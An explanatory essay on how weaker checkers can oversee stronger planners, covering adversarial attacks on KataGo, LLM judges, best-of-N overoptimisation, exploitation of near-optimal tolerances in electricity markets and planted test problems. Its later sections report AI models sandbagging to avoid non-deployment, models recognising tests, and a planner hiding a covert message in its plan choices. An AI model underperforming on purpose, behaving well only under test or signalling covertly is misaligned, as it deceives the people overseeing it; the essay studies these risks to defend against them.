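In chess, judges are no longer weaker than the players. *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) describes a later analysis in which Jean-Marc Alliot used a strong engine on 640 processors to evaluate over two million positions from 26,000 games. When a planner is stronger than any available judge, this kind of later correction isn't possible until there is a better judge.

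### Beating a stronger player at Go

A weaker player can also expose a stronger player's mistakes by exploiting them. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. Human amateurs could beat their program, but it won over 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its most successful method was to let KataGo form a ring of stones, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. A strong amateur learned the method and used it to beat top programs without help from a computer.

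In the same year, Li-Cheng Lan and colleagues looked for single positions that KataGo misplays. They took positions from games between copies of AlphaGo Zero, another superhuman program, and added two stones that made no real difference. In 58% of the games, they found additions that made KataGo, limited to a short search, choose a losing move. Most of these moves were so bad that amateurs could see the mistake.

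The rules of a game decide who won, so no expert has to judge. From any position, at least one side can avoid losing with perfect play. A program that loses from the same position with both colours must therefore have made a mistake in at least one of the games. The two losses prove this no matter how weak the opponent is or how it found its moves, just as a better plan proves that the original wasn't optimal, but they don't show which move was wrong.

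Failing to beat a program proves much less than beating it does. KataGo's developers added positions with rings of stones to its training, and the repaired program resisted the original attack. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this repair and two others: repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations of the original attack. Testing only against the old attack would have missed the underlying weakness.

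Unlike many checkers, the attackers could also play as many games as they wanted against a fixed copy of the program. A checker that receives one plan a day from a planner that keeps changing has far fewer chances to find a weakness.

### Language models that judge solutions

Most of the recent experiments on weaker judges use language models and problems with known answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions. There were 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 on academic knowledge and 901 on reasoning in ordinary language. Each model answered each problem 64 times, and the judges assessed eight of those answers without seeing the correct answer. Where possible, half of the eight were right.

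The judges were usually good at recognising right answers, but they caught fewer wrong ones as the solvers became stronger. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Weak solvers often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors, while strong solvers were more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

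A judge's verdict is therefore less informative when the solver is strong. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers. If half of a weak solver's answers are right and the judge catches 68% of the wrong ones, 75% of the accepted answers are right and 93% of the rejected answers are wrong. If 90% of a strong solver's answers are right and the judge catches 17% of the wrong ones, 91% of the accepted answers are right, barely more than the 90% of all its answers that are right. Only 27% of the rejected answers are wrong, so most of the judge's objections to the strong solver are mistakes, as in the chess model.

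Judges were more likely to reject right answers on harder problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they caught. This seems to be because judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections followed a mistake in the judge's own solution.

A stronger judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard maths problems, the average of a judge's success rates on right and wrong answers levelled off at about 65%, when guessing would give 50%. When the solver was strong, using GPT-4o as the judge improved the results only slightly more than using the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither caught many of the errors.

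*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to show the opposite. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions. Human experts spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions, and marked 58% of the steps as correct. When each model judged its own solutions, the share of steps it labelled correctly was usually higher than the share it had solved correctly. Pandit and colleagues took this as a hopeful sign that judges may not need to be as powerful as the models they judge.

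A higher score for judging than for solving is less encouraging than it sounds, because a model can achieve it while missing most errors. A judge that approves every step agrees with the experts on all the correct steps, so its score equals the solver's. To do better, it only has to catch more wrong steps than it wrongly rejects correct ones. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 steps right. As a judge of those steps, it catches 15 of the 40 wrong ones and rejects 5 of the correct ones. It has then judged 70 steps correctly but missed 25 of the 40 errors.

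The experts also marked a step as wrong whenever it relied on an earlier mistake, so noticing one mistake could help a judge label several steps correctly. Finding the first mistake was harder. GPT-5, the best of 29 judges, averaged 86.5% over right and wrong steps, but 70.6% when it had to find the first mistake or confirm that there was none. The weakest judges approved almost every step.

Pandit and colleagues compare a model's ability to judge with its own ability to solve, while Zhou and colleagues keep the judge the same and make the solver stronger. A model can judge better than it solves and still miss most of a stronger model's mistakes. The *Hard2Verify* results fit this, since all three models caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver, more easily than errors by the other two solvers. The optimistic result is therefore evidence about judges as strong as the solver, not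 about weaker ones.

Longer reasoning can partly make up for a judge's lack of skill. When gpt-oss-120B reasoned for longer, its score rose from 61.5 to 74.6 on a scale that penalises judges for being much better at one kind of step than the other. A majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

### Judging plans

Whether an action is wasteful depends on alternatives that the judge may never see, whereas a mathematical step is right or wrong regardless of the alternatives. Even checking that a plan is valid was difficult for earlier language models. In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Matthew Marquez and Subbarao Kambhampati asked GPT-4 to plan how to rearrange blocks and then criticise its own plans. It ended with valid plans for 55 of 100 problems, compared with 88 when the validator VAL provided the criticism instead. When checking its own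 plans, GPT-4 accepted 54 of the 55 valid ones, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones.

Kaya Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati later found the same pattern in planning, map-colouring problems and an arithmetic puzzle. GPT-4's results got worse when it criticised its own answers and much better when a sound program checked them. Current models are far stronger, so these error rates are out of date. But a validator such as VAL takes little compute and makes no such errors, so there is little reason to ask any language model whether a plan is valid when the task has a formal description.

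ACPBench, a set of tests published by IBM researchers in 2024, measures more directly whether a model can spot waste. It breaks planning into small questions, such as whether an action is possible now, whether a plan contains unnecessary actions and whether a fact must become true in every plan. In a harder version from 2025, models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. One task is to name an action that brings the goal closer, and a judge that can't do this reliably has little basis for calling another player's action wasteful. With few exceptions, the models tested at the time scored below 65% on each type of question in the harder version.

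A judge may also rely on outdated facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained language models on invented facts and then on changed versions of them. The models gave the new answer when asked an open question, but still accepted the old answer as correct when someone proposed it. A judge like this might give the new timetable when asked for it and still approve a plan based on the old one.

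### When should the judge ask for a stronger check?

An unreliable judge can still save work by deciding which plans need an exact search or an expert. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study judges that score each response from 0 to 1. They assume at first that the scores are calibrated, so 80% of responses scored 0.8, for example, are correct.

Suppose a judge's score is the probability that a plan is good enough. An exact search costs £10, accepting a wasteful plan loses £100 on average, and rejecting a good one loses £40. The expected loss is £100 × (1 − *w*) for accepting and £40 × *w* for rejecting. The cheapest choice is therefore to

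- accept the plan if *w* is above 0.9
- reject it if *w* is below 0.25
- run the exact search if *w* is in between.

If the search cost £30, it would never be worth running, because the expected loss from deciding without it is always below £29. The judge should then accept plans with a score above about 0.71 and reject the rest.

Besides being calibrated, a useful judge has to be sharp, meaning that its scores are often close to 0 or 1. If 70% of all plans are good, a judge that gives every plan a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but with the £10 search it would send every plan for an exact check.

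Real scores are rarely calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues designed a method that adjusts the two thresholds during use. Suppose the user wants the judge to accept at most 15% of wrong responses. Whenever the stronger check shows that a response is wrong, the acceptance threshold rises if the response scored above it and falls by a smaller amount if not. These changes balance out when about 15% of wrong responses score above the threshold. The rejection threshold works in the same way, using correct responses.

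The method must also send a few randomly chosen confident verdicts for a stronger check. Otherwise it would never detect the mistakes of a judge that accepted everything. Each random check gets more weight in the adjustment, to represent the similar responses that went unchecked. With these checks, the method keeps both error rates close to their targets over a long run, even if the judge is bad or the problems change.

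One of their experiments used small Sudoku puzzles, where a language model proposed one digit at a time and a single wrong digit could make the puzzle unsolvable:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Both error targets at 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Both at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Strong check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |

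With targets of 1%, the method used 46% fewer strong checks than constant checking and solved almost as many puzzles. The saving was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the judge's scores were less decisive. On those problems, the method reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 checks.

The targets limit the share of wrong responses that the judge accepts, not the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If 90% of a planner's plans are wasteful and the judge accepts 15% of those, the accepted wasteful plans make up 13.5% of all plans. Good plans make up only 10%, so more than half of the accepted plans are wasteful even if the judge accepts every good one. The guarantee also holds only on average over all problems, as with conformal intervals. The hybrid solver for electricity grids has neither weakness, because its quick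 check is a proven bound.

### Choosing the best of many plans

A judge can become less reliable when its scores are used to choose among many plans. Suppose one plan in a hundred has a hidden flaw that makes the judge give it a perfect score, while good plans score slightly less. If the planner submits a single plan, the chance that it has such a flaw is 1%. If the planner generates 100 plans and submits the one with the highest score, the chance is 63%, and with 500 plans it is over 99%. This can happen even if the planner doesn't intend to deceive the judge, because choosing the highest score favours the plans that the judge overrates most.

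*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) analyses a milder case, in which the judge's scores and the true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *ρ*. Choosing the highest-scoring of *N* candidates then gains, on average, *ρ* times as much true quality as choosing with a perfect judge. With a correlation of 0.5, a planner needs about 570 candidates to match the average gain from a perfect judge with 10. In this model, adding candidates always helps, but each one adds less than the last.

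Giving a judge more candidates to choose from can make the result worse. Reddy and Karmakar tested this with very short programs that had to turn given inputs into given outputs. One judge ran the programs, while the other had learned to score them from the symbols they contained. When the judge that ran the programs chose among 2,048 of them, its picks got 83% of the outputs right on average. The learned judge's picks were best at about 512 candidates and fell to 10% at 2,048, even though their scores kept rising. In a larger set of programs, quality levelled off instead of falling.

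Language models also judged ordinary programming tasks. A weak judge again became less reliable as the number of candidates grew, while a stronger judge stayed more reliable. Misleading text that another model wrote to persuade the judge did not raise the scores the judge gave, but choosing among honest attempts produced large overestimates. These experiments are small, but training against a judge can have a similar effect. In one case, a model without a critic learned to write wrong mathematical solutions that its judge accepted.

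Selecting the highest-scoring plans also undermines calibration. If 95% of all plans with a score of 0.95 are good, the share may be far lower among plans that outscored 500 others. A checker should therefore measure the judge's error rate on selected plans, not random ones. Reddy and Karmakar found that a judge learned about ten times as much from each true result when it chose the candidates itself. In another test, they trained a model to maximise a fixed judge's score, and the model's true performance fell by 90%. When the judge kept learning from true results for 10% of the answers, the model's final performance was six times as high.

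If the candidates are valid plans with known costs, the checker can add up each plan's costs and take the cheapest without a judge, and more candidates can then only help. It needs a judge for qualities that nobody can calculate, such as whether customers will accept a delivery at six in the morning, and it should keep its strong checks for the plans the judge rates highest on those qualities.

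## What can a planner hide from a checker that accepts near-optimal plans?

A planner with aims of its own doesn't have to deceive the checker if the plans it prefers pass the check. For example, a haulage contractor paid by the mile can choose longer routes than necessary, as long as each stays within the client's limit.

### What a 2% tolerance can cost

Suppose the checker accepts a plan only if it costs at most 2% more than *L*, a proven lower bound on the optimal cost *c*\*. Since *L* is at most *c*\*, every accepted plan costs at most 1.02*c*\*. If a firm's optimal routes would cost £10,000 a day, the planner can waste at most £200 a day, or £50,000 over 250 working days. This limit holds only if the checker tests every plan against a proven bound, because the planner could waste any amount on the others.

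The cap applies to each day's problem as it arises, but one day's plan can make the next day's problem more expensive. Suppose a van can finish today's round in town for £100 or at a farm for £101. Tomorrow's round will cost £100 from town or £130 from the farm. The planner chooses the farm, which is within the tolerance, and then proposes the best route from there tomorrow. Both plans pass, but together they cost £231 instead of £200, a loss of 15.5%. The checker can prevent this by having the planner look further ahead or by adding a charge for finishing in a bad place.

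### Choosing who gains

The tolerance limits the client's loss but not what others gain. Suppose a planner places 20 orders and can choose between two suppliers for each, one charging £100 and the other £101. The cheapest total is £2,000 and the most expensive is £2,020, so all 1,048,576 combinations are within 2% of the optimum. If the planner's owner also owns the more expensive suppliers, the planner can send them £2,020 of business at an extra cost to the client of only £20. It could also use its choice of combination to send a 20-bit message to a supplier who knows the code.

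With a tolerance of 0.1%, at most two orders could go to the more expensive suppliers, and only 211 combinations would pass. A smaller tolerance leaves the planner less to give away in this example, but in electricity markets it often doesn't.

### Power stations that win or lose by accident

In many electricity markets, an independent operator decides each day which power stations will run the next day. Each station's owner submits the station's costs and limits, and the operator looks for the cheapest schedule that meets demand. This problem, called unit commitment, is a mixed-integer program because starting a station is a yes-or-no decision. Operators have only a few hours to solve it, so they usually stop at a near-optimal schedule.

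When one company owned all the stations, a slightly suboptimal schedule raised its costs only a little. With separate owners, the choice of schedule also determines who makes money. *Volatility of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets* (Oren, Svoboda and Johnson, 1997) simulated such a market with a method based on a Californian utility's scheduling program. Near-optimal schedules with almost the same total cost gave individual stations significantly different profits. The effects were especially bad for stations that often set the market price.

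In *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren repeated the test with one day's data from New England, which had 276 available generators. They measured each generator's surplus, which is its market revenue minus its stated costs. Eleven schedules from an older solution method cost between 0.53% and 1.82% more than the optimum. In each, between 109 and 141 generators had a different surplus than under the optimal schedule. One generator would have lost $18,499 under the optimal schedule, but under the eleven older-method schedules its result ranged from a loss of $1,183 to a gain of $4,187.

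Branch and bound came much closer to the optimum. One of its schedules cost only $398 more than the optimal $8.07 million, yet the price in one hour was $115 per megawatt-hour instead of $60. That price calls for some caution because it seems inconsistent with another result in the paper. A $55 rise in one hour should add about $2 per megawatt-hour to the surplus of a generator that runs steadily all day, but the paper reports that no generator's surplus in this schedule changed by more than $0.02 per megawatt-hour after the operator covered any losses.

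In a more realistic model of the same market, schedules closer to the optimum didn't reliably change surpluses less. A schedule 0.13% from the optimum changed them by an average of $0.04 per megawatt-hour, while one 0.001% away changed them by $0.26. A checker that cut its tolerance from 0.13% to 0.001% would therefore have accepted the schedule that moved more money between owners and rejected the other.

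### Do the differences cancel out?

The effects might average out if the winners and losers changed at random from day to day. In *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?*, Sioshansi and Tignor simulated a year using 2005 demand data and four stopping rules. The solver stopped when its proven gap fell below 1%, 0.01% or 0.0001%, or continued to the optimum. Each day's plan covered 48 hours, so that a cheap schedule for one day wouldn't leave too few stations running the next.

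The differences didn't cancel out. The table shows the annual surplus of three generators, in thousands of dollars:

| Generator | 1% gap | 0.01% gap | 0.0001% gap | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 | 7,327 | 13,884 | 9,177 | 8,077 |
| 235 | 5,489 | 4,868 | 4,774 | 4,778 |
| 261 | 485 | 202 | 29 | 26 |

Generator 285's surplus varied by about $6.6 million, or 81% of its surplus under the optimal schedules. Much of a generator's annual difference can come from one day. On 16 September, another generator produced almost the same amount of electricity under the 0.01% rule as under the optimal schedule but earned about $234,000 less, mainly because the price in one hour was $60 instead of $502. The price differed because different stations were running elsewhere.

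Surpluses tended to vary most for flexible generators, which operators often start only for the busiest hours. By contrast, 105 generators either never ran or had the same schedule under all four rules.

These results came from a solver stopping at different points, without anyone trying to influence them. A planner that favored generator 285 could have chosen the schedules that gave the generator an extra $5.8 million, and a checker with a 1% tolerance would have accepted all of them. The planner might have found others that gave the generator more.

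### Top-up payments and self-scheduling

Most operators already make top-up payments to generators whose revenue doesn't cover their stated costs. In the New England study, these payments reduced the average difference in surplus from between $6 and $74 per megawatt-hour to less than $0.40. But the largest change in any generator's surplus stayed between about $23,600 and $33,600, because the payments only remove losses and some generators earned much more than they would have under the optimal schedule.

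Top-up payments can also encourage owners to misstate their costs. In *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs cite the case of JP Morgan in California, which ended in a $410 million settlement.

Another option is to let each owner decide when to run its stations, so that no central planner has a choice to abuse. Sioshansi, Oren and O'Neill simulated this with the New England data in *Three-Part Auctions versus Self-Commitment in Day-ahead Electricity Markets*. Production costs rose by 4.16% because the owners didn't coordinate, and total payments to generators rose by 55.9%. The comparison assumed that owners stated their costs honestly in both markets, so it doesn't include savings from reducing manipulation.

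### Making the choice worth nothing

Eldridge and his co-authors keep the central planner but change how the operator sets prices. Their example has three types of station, with five of each:

- The first type produces exactly 25 megawatt-hours or nothing, at $15 per megawatt-hour.
- The second produces anything up to 25, at $10.
- The third produces anything up to 25, at $25.

Demand is slightly above 225. Each optimal schedule uses all five $10 stations and four of the five $15 stations, with a $25 station supplying the small remainder. The planner can leave out any one of the $15 stations at the same total cost, so there are five optimal schedules.

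Under the usual rule, the price is the cost of getting a little more electricity from the stations already chosen. Only a $25 station can supply it, so the price is $25. Each of the four chosen $15 stations makes a profit of 25 × $10 = $250, while the fifth makes nothing. The planner can therefore choose which owner misses out on $250, even if the checker accepts only optimal plans.

The alternative is to take the price from a relaxation in which stations can run at a fraction of their fixed output. The extra electricity then comes from the fifth $15 station, so the price is $15. All five $15 stations make no profit whether they run or not, so their owners have nothing to gain by influencing the planner.

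In real markets the rule doesn't remove every difference, but Eldridge and colleagues prove a limit. If *c* is the schedule's cost, *L* a proven lower bound and *R* the minimum cost in the relaxation that sets the prices, then the changes in all profits and in consumers' benefit, compared with an optimal schedule, add up to at most

2(*c* − *L*) + 4(*c* − *R*).

For a schedule that costs $1,000,000, with *L* = $999,000 and *R* = $997,000, the limit is $14,000. This limit holds even if the planner picked the schedule to favour one owner.

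They tested the rule on a standard system of 96 generators and on data from PJM, the largest US market operator, with about 1,000. The average total of these changes, as a percentage of cost, was:

| Pricing rule | 96 generators | PJM |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 10.1% | 0.80% |
| Loose relaxation | 2.28% | 0.02% |
| Tight relaxation | 0.12% | 0.01% |

On the PJM data, consumers' energy payments averaged 1.76 times the system's cost under both the usual rule and the tight relaxation, so the more stable profits didn't come from higher prices. The operator can use this remedy because it controls the payments, but the remedy wouldn't help a client whose planner has a private interest in one supplier.

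### Announcing a threshold

Sometimes the checker has no lower bound and can only accept or reject what the planner proposes. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) shows that the checker can still get about half the value it would get by searching for itself. One of its examples is a regulator that has to approve a merger but relies on the companies to work out its structure.

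In the main model, the planner examines *n* candidate plans, drawn independently from the same distribution. Each plan has one value to the checker and another to the planner. The checker announces in advance that it will accept any plan whose value to the checker is at least *θ*. The planner then proposes the acceptable plan with the highest value to the planner.

The checker sets *θ* to the median value of the best of *n* candidates, so there is a 50% chance that at least one candidate reaches it. Leaving aside ties, the argument has three steps:

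1. Half the time, some candidate reaches *θ*. The planner proposes one, and the checker gets at least *θ*. This contributes at least *θ*/2 to the average.
2. Consider a candidate worth more than *θ*. At least half the time, no other candidate reaches *θ*, so the planner has to propose this one and the checker also gets the excess. On average, the checker therefore gets at least half the sum of all the candidates' excesses.
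3. The best candidate is worth at most *θ* plus that sum, so the checker gets at least half of the best candidate's average value.

The argument doesn't use the planner's preferences, so the guarantee holds even if they are the opposite of the checker's. The mathematics comes from a problem about a gambler who sees prizes one at a time and must take or refuse each one immediately. Here the planner's order of preference replaces the order in which the prizes arrive.

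Suppose a planner examines 10 routes, and each saves the firm a random amount between £0 and £100 compared with its current route. The best of the 10 saves £91 on average. The median rule sets *θ* at about £93 and guarantees an average saving of at least £45. A threshold of £80 guarantees at least £71, because some route reaches it 89% of the time. The median rule is still useful because it works for every distribution.

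If the planner's and checker's values are independent and vary continuously, a suitable threshold guarantees at least 63% of the best candidate's value. If the checker can also see how much the proposed plan benefits the planner, it can set a higher threshold for plans that benefit the planner a lot, and the guarantee approaches 75% as *n* grows. Asking for several proposals doesn't help in this model, because a single proposal and a fixed set of acceptable plans can reproduce the result of any more elaborate procedure. The model has only one planner, so this result doesn't rule out that adding a rival planner could help.

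The checker needs no certificate because it doesn't claim that the accepted plan is optimal. It only has to measure that plan's value and calculate *θ*, which requires knowing *n* and the distribution of values. The guarantee is an average over many searches and compares the accepted plan with the best of the planner's candidates. If all the candidates are far from optimal, the accepted plan will be too.

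The checker must also enforce its stated threshold. If the best route saves £75 and the threshold is £80, rejecting that route leaves the firm with its current route and no saving. A planner that expects the firm to accept a smaller saving anyway can ignore the threshold and propose the route it prefers.

### Planners that hold back

The checker often has to estimate the distribution of values from the planner's earlier proposals, and a strategic planner can make those proposals worse on purpose. Suppose it does this for a year, so that its routes seem to save between £0 and £50 instead of between £0 and £100. By the same reasoning as before, the firm might choose a threshold of £40 instead of £80, and its guaranteed average saving would fall from £71 to about £40.

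AI researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that some OpenAI models sandbagged in artificial tests. In one test, the model o3 could read documents suggesting that a high score in chemistry would prevent its deployment. It sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose and explained why in its written reasoning. The tests show that a model can choose to underperform when it has a reason, but they don't measure how often models do so in ordinary work.

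Later that year, the UK AI Security Institute published an experiment in which one team trained some models to hide their abilities and another team tried to identify those models. The second team couldn't do so reliably. They couldn't identify a model from its answers when it copied the mistakes of a weaker one. Further training on correct examples usually restored the hidden ability, but it also improved some honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

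When the checker can certify that a plan is within the tolerance of optimal, detecting a planner that holds back is less important, because the planner can't waste more than the tolerance. The risk is greater when the best available bound on the optimum is loose, because the planner can then submit a wasteful plan and attribute the gap to the bound.

### Problems with known answers

One way to catch a planner that holds back is to mix in problems whose optimal cost the checker already knows. For the robot problem, the checker can choose the answer first and then build the cost table around it:

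1. Choose a plan, such as A2, B3, C1.
2. Choose prices, such as 5, 8 and 3 for the robots and 0, 0 and 1 for the tasks.
3. Set the cost of each pairing in the plan to the sum of its two prices, which gives 5, 9 and 3.
4. Set every other cost to at least the sum of its prices.

Weak duality implies that no plan for this table costs less than 17, so the chosen plan is optimal. The checker only had to do some addition, and it could check a plan for a thousand robots the same way.

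If the planner can't distinguish these planted problems from real ones, a few dozen are enough to detect frequent waste. A planner that wastes money on 10% of problems has less than a 5% chance of getting through 29 planted ones undetected. But if it recognises 80% of the planted problems and behaves well on those, the chance rises to 56%, and the checker needs 149 planted problems to bring it back below 5%. If it recognises all of them, the checker can't detect the waste this way, however many it plants.

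A serious objection is that the planner may recognize planted problems. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading language models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. How a planted problem is built can also reveal it. For example, a checker could design a map on which the Held–Karp bound exactly equals the length of the planted tour. On real maps the optimal tour is usually slightly longer than the bound, so a planner could calculate the bound and treat an exact match as a sign that the problem was planted.

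A real problem from the past is harder to recognise as a test. The checker can spend a month looking for a good plan for one old delivery day, then change the names and dates and submit the problem again. If the planner returns a worse plan than the checker found, the checker knows that plan isn't optimal, even without knowing the optimum. But this doesn't show whether the planner held back or failed to find a better plan, and a planner that keeps records may recognise the distances.

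The checker can keep the planner from recognizing which plans will be checked by choosing them after the planner has submitted them all. It might pick 29 of the year's plans at random and search for a better alternative to each. The planner then can't behave well only on those 29. However, the checker no longer knows the right answers, so its search can miss wasteful plans. If the planner wastes money on 10% of plans and the search exposes only half of the wasteful ones, the chance of finding nothing in 29 plans is about 23%.
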